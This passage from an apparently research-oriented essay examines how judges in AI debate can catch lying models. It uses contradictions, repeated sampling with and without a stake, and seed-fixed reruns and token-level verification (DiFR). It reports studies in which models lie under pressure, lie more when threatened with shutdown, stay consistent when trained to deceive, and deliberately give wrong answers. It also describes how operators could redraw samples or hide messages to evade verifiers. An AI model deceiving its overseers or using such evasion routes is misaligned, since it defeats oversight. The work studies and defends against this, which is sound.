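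A third reply noted that questions are supposed to advance the questioner's own argument. The reply was about a different trick, in which copies always answer "yes", but it also suggests a drawback to asking obscure questions. Under the 2020 rules, a debater cross-examines instead of making an argument, so a pointless question wastes a turn. That deters obscure questions only if the judge gives the resulting contradiction little weight, because a questioner who can win the debate outright with a contradiction doesn't need further arguments.

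The judge can turn this last reply into a requirement that the questioner state, before asking, which step of the opponent's argument would fail under each possible answer. The iceberg question meets this requirement because each meaning of "the iceberg" makes a different step fail. The question about the tree does not, because neither answer affects any step. Stating the connection in advance also prevents a debater who is caught on a point from then arguing that the point is irrelevant, a common tactic that one of the readers described.

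The judge needs a noise rate for the particular question asked, because even a question relevant to the argument can be so hard that honest copies of the model disagree on it. Honest copies should also be allowed to answer that the question is ambiguous, since a liar gains little by using that answer to evade.

### How often lying models contradict themselves

All these calculations depend on how often liars contradict themselves, and measured rates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) report an early set of measurements in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They told GPT-3.5 to lie about questions it could answer correctly, then asked 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?". They asked each follow-up separately, with the conversation restored to the point just after the lie, so the method resembled questioning frozen copies.

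GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups, and in more than 90% when its prompts had it think through the lie privately first. None of the prompts told it to stand by them. After researchers trained GPT-3, an older model, on single false answers, it stood by 47% of its lies. That rose to 100% when the training examples followed each false answer with a confirmation. The extra turn was enough to remove the contradictions that a cross-examiner would look for.

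If every failure to stand by a lie counts as a contradiction, GPT-3.5's rate was below 20%, and the likelihood ratio would be at most about 2.1 if honest models contradict themselves 5% of the time. For the two versions of GPT-3, the ratio would be about 5.6 and zero. The comparison is rough, because honest models also waver under such questions. When building training data for a lie detector in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had to discard cases in which a model confessed to lying after answering honestly. "Are you sure?" is also an easy question for a liar, who can say yes without remembering or extending the false story.

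In a small qualitative test, Pacchiardi and colleagues distracted a lying model with unrelated questions, told it that it could stop lying, or talked with it about the ethics of lying. The model then often gave the correct answer to the original question, but it never admitted that it had lied. They warn that this inconsistency is not always strong evidence of lying, since a lying model can often give a reasonable explanation for it.

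In a harder test, the model has to build on its lie. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told models to answer 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions deceptively and to keep their deceptions consistent. After a false answer, the model had to write about an unrelated topic, then answer either a paraphrase of the original question or, for translation and arithmetic, a new question that depended on its earlier answer. The last column below shows the number of consistent second lies divided by the number of first lies.

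| Model | First lies | Lied again | Second lie fitted the first | Share of first lies kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 244 | 198 | 173 | 71% |
| o1 | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 544 | 39 | 23 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 547 | 44 | 22 | 4% |

The instruction to deceive was in the user's message, except for o1, which refused it there but often followed it in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Vaugrante and colleagues measure consistency only among second lies, which makes Gemini look consistent 59% of the time even though it rarely lied a second time. For a cross-examiner, a truthful second answer exposes the first lie just as well as a second lie that contradicts it.

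Up to 96% of the first lies by Gemini and Llama would therefore have left a contradiction to show, compared with up to 29% for GPT-4o. With two draws and 5% honest noise, the likelihood ratios are about 10 and 3, so the same contradiction would make a judge 91% sure that Gemini or Llama was lying, but only 75% sure that GPT-4o was. The models are old, and most of them ran at temperature zero, but the rates still differ enough that one model's rate shouldn't be used for another.

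Newer work has found contradictions in some models only when they had a strong reason to lie. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models choose a secret object from a short list and answer a few questions about it. They then copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object on the list. If every copy denied its object, the model had contradicted itself. They ran 300 games under each condition:

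| Model | No stake | A "yes" loses the game | Losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The zeros in the first column come from runs at temperature zero, with the chosen object written into every reply, so they don't measure the noise rate in an ordinary debate. The test detects a lie only when the copies contradict each other, so a model whose copies all named the same wrong object would have passed as honest. The figures in the last column therefore don't mean that liars contradicted themselves 42% of the time.

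*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It counts a lie when a model's answer under pressure contradicts the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of such cases ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These figures show that pressure often produces contradictions, but they leave out any lie that a model also tells in answer to the neutral questions.

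To measure how many lying models stay consistent, researchers need a way to identify lies that doesn't depend on contradictions. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. They checked for the belief in the models' written reasoning, which a questioner would not see. They excluded only one other version for lying too inconsistently. They do not give a contradiction rate, but their results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can produce models that keep denying a belief when asked directly.

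They also retested a detector from Pacchiardi and colleagues, which checks a model's answers to dozens of unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after a suspected lie, for a pattern that suggests lying. It reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models following an instruction to lie, but scored 0.50, the same as guessing, on the models trained to lie.

Indirect questions worked better than direct ones. One of the models believed that the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. On questions like this, where the answer depends on the user's gender but the question doesn't ask about it, the gender-trained models acted on the belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Those figures include cases where the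 belief appeared only in the reasoning, so the rate of visible contradictions was lower. The example shows why a questioner should ask about a claim's consequences as well as the claim itself.

Models may also rate a lie as unlikely when asked how likely it is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found that models gave their own false answers low ratings even while presenting them persuasively. The ratings stayed low when the same model saw the answer in a new conversation, without the instruction that had produced it. A frozen copy in a debate still has a side to defend, so it may reveal less than a copy in a new conversation. But some models that other researchers trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger rated their false answers as probably true, which leaves the questioner no discrepancy to show.

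### What a consistent story is worth

Consistent answers also have a likelihood ratio. Two copies agree 90.5% of the time if the debater is honest with 5% noise, and 40% of the time if it is the unsteady liar assumed earlier, so agreement favors honesty by about 2.3 to one. Ten matching answers favor it by 99 to one.

If the alternative to an honest debater is a liar that never wavers, however, the same ten answers are slight evidence of lying, because that liar always produces them and the honest debater does so only 60% of the time. The judge doesn't know which kind of liar it may be facing. If half of all liars are unsteady and half never waver, ten matching answers favor honesty by just 1.2 to one, which turns even odds into a 54% chance that the debater is honest.

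Asking more questions does not remove this limit. If a share *s* of liars never contradict themselves, the ratio in favor of honesty cannot exceed 1/*s*, however many answers agree and however consistent honest debaters are. If half of liars are in that group, the best possible ratio is 2, and the judge can be at most 67% sure. To be 90% sure of a debater's honesty from consistency alone, the judge would have to know that at most one liar in nine can stay consistent. The results for GPT-3 and the trained Qwen models make that hard to assume, particularly for debaters that have learned from many rounds of cross-examination.

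The steady liars also weaken the evidence from a contradiction, but by less. If half of all liars never contradict themselves, the ratio for a pair of conflicting answers falls from 6.3 to 3.2, and the judge should be 76% sure that the debater is lying. A contradiction can therefore still be useful evidence of lying even when consistency is almost no evidence of honesty. But a liar who keeps to one story gives the honest side a fixed meaning to attack.

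## Testing whether contradictions follow the debater's interest

Sampling noise spreads a model's answers the same way whether or not anything depends on them, while strategy shifts them toward whatever helps the debater. A judge who suspects a strategic contradiction can therefore ask the same question many times with something at stake and many times without, and compare the two distributions of answers.

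### Asking with and without a stake

In the iceberg example, suppose the opponent attacks the second step, which says that the tub overflows. That step fails if "the iceberg" means only the ice, so after the attack the debater benefits from having meant the ice and the air together. The questioner takes 20 copies of the debater frozen just before the attack and 20 frozen just after it, and asks each copy whether "the iceberg" meant only the ice. The question's wording and the temperature stay the same, and no copy sees another's answer.

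Suppose 18 of the 20 copies say yes before the attack, but only 5 of the 20 say yes after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the attack made no difference. It imagines shuffling all 40 answers, 23 of them yes, and dealing them into two groups of 20. The chance that one group gets 18 or more of the yes answers is

$$2\times\frac{\binom{20}{18}\binom{20}{5}+\binom{20}{19}\binom{20}{4}+\binom{20}{20}\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{40}{23}}\approx 0.00007$$

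or about one in 15,000. If 15 copies say yes after the attack instead of 5, the probability is 0.41, so chance alone would produce a gap like that in about two tests out of five.

A fall from 18 to 15 is not evidence of honesty, though, because with so few answers the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 9 percentage points to a fall of 38. The questioner would need about 110 copies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 75%. A figure like 0.00007 is also not the probability that the debater is honest. To calculate that probability, the judge still needs the prior odds and a likelihood ratio for a shift that large.

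The questioner should write down in advance which answer would help the debater after the attack, because a shift toward the damaging answer is not evidence of strategy. The significance threshold should also be divided by the number of questions. With 20 questions, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0025 for each question keeps the chance that an honest debater fails any of them to 5% or less. The fall from 18 to 5 would still be significant at this threshold.

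### Ruling out other reasons for a shift

Any text added to the debate, including an attack, can change a model's answers. To check for this, the questioner can freeze another 20 copies after an attack of the same length and tone on an irrelevant point, such as the temperature of the water. If 17 of them say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, the extra text had little effect, and the difference between 17 and 5 is very unlikely to be chance (about 0.0003). If only 7 do, irrelevant attacks also change the debater's answer. A difference at least as large as that between 7 and 5 would arise by chance with a probability of 0.73, so there is no sign that the content of the attack mattered.

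The iceberg argument allows a stronger check, because an attack on its first step reverses the debater's interest. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater benefits from saying it meant only the ice, since the displacement of the ice alone does increase. The questioner can give this attack to half the copies of the debater and the other attack to the rest. Both halves face an opponent, so a general effect of being challenged should move their answers in the same direction, whereas a debater following its interest will give answers that move in opposite directions.

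An honest debater may also change its answer because it has learned something. If the opponent finds an arithmetic mistake, the debater should correct the result, and the correction may happen to help its case. The test therefore works best on questions about what the debater meant or did earlier, because later arguments cannot change the facts about either. Even then, an honest debater may realize that it never settled on a meaning, and it should be free to say so.

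The test can also miss a lie. Copies frozen before the attack have already been told which side they are on, so if the question reveals which answer would help that side, both groups have the same incentive to give it. A debater that consistently gives the same false meaning will also pass. An unchanged distribution of answers is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

### Inferring deception from long and short questions

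*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, by Wu, Du and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, tries to detect deception when nobody has given the model a reason to lie. A model reads a shuffled list of facts, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and answers yes or no when asked whether the first person in a chain can contact the last. Under the rules, contact passes along the chain, runs in one direction only, and is possible only if the facts imply it. The task is equivalent to deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another.

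The answer is yes if the chain is complete and no if one link is missing. After each question about a broken chain, the model gets a follow-up question in the same conversation. It covers a stretch half as long with the same gap, so the answer is still no. Wu and colleagues gave 16 models 1,000 questions of each type at each of seven lengths, from 3 people to 80.

They compute two scores. The "deceptive intention score" compares a model's accuracy on complete chains with its accuracy on broken ones:

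$$\rho=\frac12\log\left(\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{complete})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{broken})}\times\frac{P(\text{no}\mid\text{complete, reversed})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{broken, reversed})}\right)$$

A positive score means the model tends to treat broken chains as complete, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication. A negative score means it tends to miss real connections, which they call concealment.

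The reversed questions ask whether one person *cannot* contact another, which swaps the right answers and cancels out any bias toward answering "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" too often and gets 90% of complete chains right but only 60% of broken ones, a ratio of 1.5. On reversed questions, the same bias gives 60% on complete chains and 90% on broken ones, a ratio of 0.67. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the score is 0. If the model were instead biased toward treating people as connected, it would get 90% and 60% in both versions, and the score would be about 0.41 (using natural logarithms).

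The "deceptive behavior score" is the probability that a model gets the long question about a broken chain wrong and the short follow-up right. Wu and colleagues measure this for direct and reversed questions and take the geometric mean:

$$\delta=\sqrt{\delta_{\text{direct}}\times\delta_{\text{reversed}}}$$

This method treats the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to express. The idea comes from psychological research on lying, which suggests that people are more likely to answer truthfully when a question takes little mental effort.

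For OpenAI's models and chains of ten people, the behavior scores were as follows.

| Model | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.379 | 0.584 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.174 | 0.280 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.415 | 0.174 | 0.269 |
| o3-mini | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| o4-mini | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The geometric mean can hide an inconsistency that appears in only one version. For example, o3-mini contradicted itself on about a tenth of the reversed questions but got a combined score of zero.

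For most models, both scores grew as the chains got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models began to show the inconsistency at about 20 people, while the smaller phi-4 showed it at five. When scores were averaged over all lengths, models with a high score on one measure tended to have a high score on the other (rank correlation above 0.7). Models usually erred in the same direction at every length, with o3-mini missing connections and Qwen3-235B inventing them. The intention score rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so newer models were not always more consistent in this sense.

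### Could a shortcut produce the same scores?

Wu and colleagues use the two scores to separate four patterns. They illustrate the patterns with the question of which company developed the first commercial microprocessor (Intel), asked with and without a remark that the user has always been loyal to Intel's rival AMD.

| Pattern | Plain question | With the remark about AMD | Intention score | Behavior score |
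|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Intel every time | Intel every time | Low | Low |
| Guessing | A different company each time | A different company each time | Low | High |
| Hallucination | AMD every time | AMD every time | High | Low |
| Deception | Intel every time | AMD every time | High | High |

The microprocessor example compares answers with and without a stake, because the remark gives the model a reason to please the user. The main experiment has no such remark. It varies the length of the chain, and a longer chain makes the question harder without making either answer more useful to the model. The argument for deception then depends on assuming that a model that can find a gap in a short chain also knew about the gap when it answered the long question.

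A model that takes shortcuts would violate this assumption. Suppose it traces short chains properly and gets 95% of them right, but on long ones it skips the search and 80% of the time says the people are connected. It then answers correctly on 80% of complete long chains and 20% of broken ones, so its intention score is log 4, or about 1.39. Its behavior score is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. Both scores are high, so the model would count as deceptive, even though it never worked out the answer it supposedly concealed.

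If the same model guessed evenly on long chains, its scores would be 0 and about 0.48, which is the guessing pattern. Under this scheme, a model can therefore count as deceptive rather than guessing just because its guesses lean one way. The correlation between the scores doesn't distinguish deception from guessing either, because both scores depend on errors on long chains, and harder questions produce more errors whatever their cause.

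The written reasoning of two Qwen models is at least as consistent with a shortcut as with a lie. In one problem with 80 people, Qwen3-235B included the missing link in a list of real ones and concluded that the chain was complete. On the shorter follow-up, it reasoned about six times as long and correctly found no connection. The model never stated an intention to deceive, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may look for shortcuts on difficult problems, although they think this leads to deception. When its answers to direct questions about 80 people were inconsistent, its initial reasoning averaged less than half the usual length. The difference was smaller for reversed questions.

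After one failed search, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, wrote that it had checked all possible paths, though it had not mentioned everyone in the chain. On complete chains of 80 people, its wrong answers included 72% of the names on average, compared with 95% for its right answers. Its claim to have checked all paths was false, but a model that had lost track of the names might make the same claim by mistake.

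Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say neither score alone can establish deception, because a high intention score may reflect a consistent mistake, and a high behavior score may come from a model that can't solve long problems and guesses at random. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception, but this argument doesn't rule out a one-sided shortcut. They also say their method doesn't identify the supposed intention.

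They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for OpenAI models on chains of ten people, and both scores stayed about the same. This suggests that random sampling is not the main cause of the inconsistency, at least for those models at that length. A shortcut would also produce stable scores, since a model can take the same shortcut at any temperature.

In one further experiment, Wu and colleagues did add a stake. They told GPT-4o and the small Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed and wanted the model to confirm it. Both models moved toward claiming a connection. The shift may have been sycophancy, or the models may have used the intuition as a hint about a problem they couldn't solve. But the behavior score barely changed, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the score depends mainly on the question's length. If a debater fails a long question and passes a short one,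 a judge should therefore suspect difficulty first, and vary the stake at a fixed length before suspecting strategy.

### Requiring a stable belief first

MASK, a test by Ren and colleagues of whether models lie under pressure, changes the model's stake in the answer and also checks that the model has a belief to contradict. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write for an organization that would benefit from the falsehood. The other prompts are neutral questions about the claim.

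In the neutral part, a program asks the direct question three times. If the answers differ, the tested model counts as having no stable belief. If they agree and the claim is a yes-or-no matter, the program asks two related questions to check whether the belief is consistent. A language model then classifies each answer by which version of the claim it supports. Only a contradiction of a stable belief counts as a lie, so evasive answers and cases without a stable belief do not.

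This procedure removes much of the sampling noise. Suppose that pressure has no effect and that a model answers a yes-or-no question with noise rate *p*. The three neutral answers must agree with each other and differ from the answer under pressure before the model counts as lying, and the probability of this is

$$p(1-p)\left[(1-p)^2+p^2\right]$$

At a noise rate of 5%, this gives 4.3%, compared with a 9.5% chance that two single answers disagree. At 30%, the figures are 12% and 42%. The first figure cannot exceed 12.5%, even for a model that answers by coin toss, and the two related questions reduce it further. The leading models' lie rates were all more than twice this maximum, too high for noise of this kind to explain.

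Two checks support the labels. The automated verdicts matched verdicts based on human labeling in 86.4% of 150 cases. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, a follow-up message removed the pressure, and the model's report of whether it had lied matched the test's verdict 83.6% of the time.

The answer under pressure is also random, but the main test samples it only once. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of examples, up from 26.6% in a single run. GPT-4o rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. If Claude had been equally likely to lie on every example, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on about 95% of them. So some prompts made it lie reliably, many never did, and others sometimes did. In a debate, the questioner should repeat the question under attack as often as the neutral one.

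Setting aside unstable beliefs protects honest models, but it makes the usual honesty score hard to interpret. That score is the share of examples on which a model does not lie, so confusion and evasion both raise it. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of examples, so its honesty score is 86.9%, yet it was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a lower honesty score, 73.4%, although it was explicitly honest on 47.6% of examples. *Smarter Models Lie Less* makes the same objection and calls for ranking models by explicit honesty.

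Some newer models lie much less on this test. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty score is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. Many other models score near or below 50%. Evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% may still have given many answers that were not explicitly honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

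Progress has not been steady, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tests seven newer models from various developers. Most still fit the original finding that models trained with more computing power lie more often, but two were much more honest than that trend predicts.

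MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, but a model with an incentive to deceive may omit facts instead. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B incentives to deceive without instructing it to. On a scale from 0 to 100, its responses averaged 6 for fabrication in scenarios designed to encourage fabrication, and 50 for omission in scenarios designed to encourage omission. A cross-examiner who looks only for contradictions would miss most deception by omission, and so should also ask directly about facts the debater has left out.

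### When is a shift strategic?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that even a large shift under pressure may not be an attempt to deceive. They discuss how to test lie detectors, including ones that read a model's internal activity. These tests require examples researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think current examples are not good enough.

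Misleading behavior can be a learned response rather than strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests habit rather than a plan to change what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

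Role-play raises a different difficulty. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it took the situation to be real. They also asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in actual use. The larger and newer models judged most types of MASK prompt unrealistic, although the question itself may have biased them toward that answer.

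A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A model that says it is Gemini in one context and Qwen in another contradicts itself, but it may not be lying in either.

In another of their examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Its answers would shift sharply depending on what was at stake, and a judge who saw only the letters would mistake this for concealment, so the questioner should show the judge whole answers.

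The more general problem behind these cases is that we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two may fit the same behavior. With an animal, we can often work out what it believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. Smith and colleagues suggest that there may sometimes be no fact about which combination of beliefs and goals is right for a model. Training a model to lie does not avoid the problem. Cooney and colleagues show that existing models trained to lie often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say.

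In a debate, the questioner can predict the direction of a strategic shift without first discovering what the model wants, because the rules determine who wins and the opponent's attack determines which answer would help. Smith and colleagues also think that researchers can learn by changing a model's situation slightly and watching how its behavior responds. A questioner could adapt the test of the skeptical owner by telling some copies that the judge already has a record of what "the iceberg" meant. If they stop claiming that the term included the air, the original shift probably depended on the chance of persuading the judge. If they keep claiming it, a learned response becomes more likely, unless they don't believe the questioner.

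The judge can act on a shift without deciding whether a plan, a habit or a role caused it. Suppose the copies say "only the ice" 18 times out of 20 before the attack and 5 times out of 20 after it. Suppose also that the irrelevant attack has no such effect, and that the attack on the first step pushes the answers the other way. What the debater says it meant then depends on which meaning would help it. The judge should hold the debater to the meaning that its copies gave before the attack.

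## What fixed seeds and exact reruns can settle

A judge who controls the machines that run the debaters can check where a contradictory answer came from. A computer produces the random draws behind each answer from a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same seed, model and text should produce the same answer. An exact rerun can show that the debater really drew a quoted answer, but not why it was inclined to give it.

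### How a seed picks a token

As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*, most modern programs for running language models draw tokens with the Gumbel-max rule. The program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the rule is

$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T g_i),\qquad g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

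where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this shape, called Gumbel noise, makes each token win with exactly the probability that the scores and temperature imply. The seed fixes the noise. The scores still come from the model and the text it is reading.

Suppose a copy of the debater must say in one word what "the iceberg" includes. The model gives "ice" a score of 2, "both" a score of 1 and "unsure" a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Two seeds, A and B, might give the following results.

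| Token | Score | Noise from A | Total with A | Noise from B | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 2.00 | 0.37 | 2.37 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| both | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| unsure | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Seed A gives "both" and seed B gives "ice". Every rerun with seed A adds the same three numbers, so it picks "both" again, even though the model's probabilities favor "ice" by almost three to one.

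A rerun also needs the same temperature, because temperature scales the noise. Below about 0.53, seed A gives "ice", since the noise is too small to close the gap between the top two scores. At zero the noise disappears, and every seed gives "ice".

Some programs, including Hugging Face's, instead divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, draw one number in that range, and pick the token whose share contains it. In the example, "ice" would take the range up to 0.67, "both" the range from there to 0.91, and "unsure" the rest. Each token has the same probability under both rules, but the same seed can produce different tokens, so the judge has to know which rule the debater's program uses.

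### Why the same seed can still give different answers

Repeating a run with the same seed or at temperature zero often produces different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to changes in how many requests a server handles at once.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

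A model's scores come from sums of thousands of numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how its chips divide each sum. When the batch is large, each processor core can handle whole sums by itself. When it is small, the program may split a sum among several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

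Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, and the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for why reruns differ, which is that cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order.

To see how much batch size matters, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference wasn't a contradiction. The lab didn't count how many of the 80 texts contradicted each other.

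The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test, a server running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the usual kernels.

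LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, an open-source program for running models, by about 34% on average. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so runs above temperature zero can be repeatable too. In the most variable of its tests, 50 trials gave 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. At the time, deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. A cross-examination involves far fewer answers than a commercial service, so a judge could probably accept the slowdown.

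### Checking an answer token by token

Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") to work even when the verifier's equipment differs from the provider's. The two sides first agree on a specification, which includes the model's weights, the precision of its arithmetic, the temperature and the seed. The verifier then decides between two hypotheses:

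- $H_0$: the provider followed the specification, and any differences come from harmless numerical noise.
- $H_1$: the provider departed from the specification, for example by using a different model or temperature.

The verifier does not generate a new answer. It runs the question and the provider's whole answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. It then adds the noise from the agreed seed to find the token that should have won, $\hat t$, and compares it with the token the provider reported, $t^*$:

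$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

If the tokens match, the gap $\delta$ is zero. In the iceberg example, a provider who reported "ice" under seed A would produce a gap of 0.88 (3.25 − 2.37). The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and rejects $H_0$ if the average exceeds a threshold set using trusted runs.

Each position is checked against the text the provider reported, so one early difference doesn't affect the comparison of later positions. This helps explain how over 98% of tokens could match in tests on three open models, even though whole texts often differ between reruns.

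DiFR could distinguish the agreed model from a cheaper version with its weights rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing). The verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, in which the provider only stored the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely. When the trusted runs came from a mixture of chips, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but giving more weight to rare large gaps restored strong performance.

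Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, define the variation that remains once the seed is fixed. Their "fixed-seed posterior" is the probability that seed $\sigma$ produces token *t*, given that numerical noise makes the model's probabilities $p$ slightly different on each run:

$$P_{\text{seed}}(t\mid\sigma)=\Pr_{p}\big[\text{Sample}(p,\sigma)=t\big]$$

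Suppose numerical noise shifts the gap between "both" and "ice" with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under seed A, "both" leads by 0.88 and practically always wins. If "both" led by only 0.05 under another seed, "ice" would win 31% of the time. The judge should be suspicious of "ice" in the first case but accept either word in the second.

### What a matching answer rules out

The operator who runs the copies and reports their answers could help one debater win by editing an answer, substituting another model, or redrawing until a convenient answer appeared. If a rerun with the agreed seed reproduces the reported answer, that is strong evidence that none of these happened.

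Redrawing would be especially hard to catch without a fixed seed. Suppose copies of a lying model give an incriminating answer 20% of the time. An operator who secretly redraws once whenever that answer appears cuts the rate to 4%, and a second redraw cuts it to 0.8%. The remaining answers all come from the agreed model, so a test that only checks whether the text is typical of that model will not catch the operator. If the judge fixes the seed, only one draw is permitted.

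Adjusting the temperature can also hide a change to a model from tests of whether its text is typical. Karvonen and colleagues rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, then adjusted its temperature until its tokens were as predictable on average as the original model's. Detectors that relied on this average did little better than chance, while DiFR remained accurate.

They also developed fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which reveal the 4-bit version after two tokens and don't need a shared seed. But a provider could record the right fingerprints by running the right model over any text, including text the model didn't write. The fingerprints therefore show that the model processed the text, while a match with the seed shows that the model could have written it under the agreed draw.

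Assigned seeds also help a judge weigh contradictions. Two contradictory answers are stronger evidence if the questioner drew only those two than if it picked them from ten. If the judge assigns two seeds in advance and rerunning the model with those seeds reproduces both answers, the judge knows there were only two draws without trusting anyone's count.

A rerun can also expose technical faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Among other errors, it put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A fault like this could make an honest debater contradict itself.

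An operator still has some room to cheat if the verifier uses different equipment. In 1,000 tokens of reasoning, up to about 20 may differ from the verifier's choice for harmless reasons, usually with two or three plausible tokens at each point. The operator could try the alternatives until the reasoning led to the answer it wanted. Rinberg and colleagues, who study attackers that smuggle out a model's weights inside its answers, expect them to hide messages in this harmless variation. Matching equipment and batch-invariant kernels would remove the variation, and every token would then have to match the verifier's.

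Most of the evidence for DiFR concerns batches of text, but a cross-examined copy may reply in a dozen words. The judge should therefore keep the copy's full reasoning, which contains many more tokens to check. The verifier also needs that reasoning to compute the scores for the final answer.

### What the same draw leaves open

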